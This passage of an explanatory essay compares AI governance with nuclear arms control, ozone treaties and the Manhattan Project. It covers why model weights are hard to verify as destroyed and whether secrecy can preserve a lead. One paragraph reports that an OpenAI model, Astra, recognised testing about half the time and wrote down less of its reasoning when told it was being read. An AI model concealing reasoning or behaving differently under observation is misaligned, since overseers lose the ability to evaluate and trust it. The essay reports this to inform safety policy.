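Amodei thinks a full pause is neither possible nor desirable, partly because it could allow authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If he is right about how long safety will take, voluntary delays by American companies cannot be enough.

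### Where the analogies break down

Anthropic has pointed to the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for slowing AI, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Inspectors can watch soldiers destroy a missile, and South Africa could let them account for the uranium from its six bombs. But an AI model is a set of files. Barnett writes that the weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and that ordinary training creates many copies. A company could delete every copy and be unable to prove it. Even the chips are harder to find than uranium, because they are not radioactive.

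Tests may also become less reliable as AI systems improve. 80,000 Hours reports that Astra, a new OpenAI model, recognised about half the time that researchers were testing it, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it that someone was reading. The testers said they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. A run of good test results therefore may not provide the kind of evidence that good ozone measurements do, because measuring the ozone layer does not change its chemistry.

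The danger from AI may also grow in a way that has no close parallel in the older cases. AI already helps researchers build more capable AI, whereas CFCs did not help chemists invent more destructive chemicals. Barnett adds that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model will be the first to speed up research dangerously. Governments could lose the chance to control AI without noticing, so he recommends acting before the evidence is clear and accepting the burden of precautions that may turn out to be unnecessary.

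The older cases are also a poor guide to dangers that nobody would survive. The closest example is the wartime fear of igniting the atmosphere, but it turned out to be unfounded, so the physicists never had to abandon a weapon their government wanted. Mirror life could become a better example if somebody learns how to make it.

History is a more reliable guide to how people and governments behave than to how a new technology will behave. Hatz describes a study by Ord, which found that Soviet spies obtained the secrets of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, despite very strict security. Ord concludes that the developers of powerful AI should not count on secrecy to give them a long lead to make it safe. This reasoning applies even though AI and bombs have little in common physically, because spies can copy ideas in either field. The failure of the Baruch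 Plan suggests that rivals would also have a strong reason to refuse an AI treaty that locked in one country's lead.
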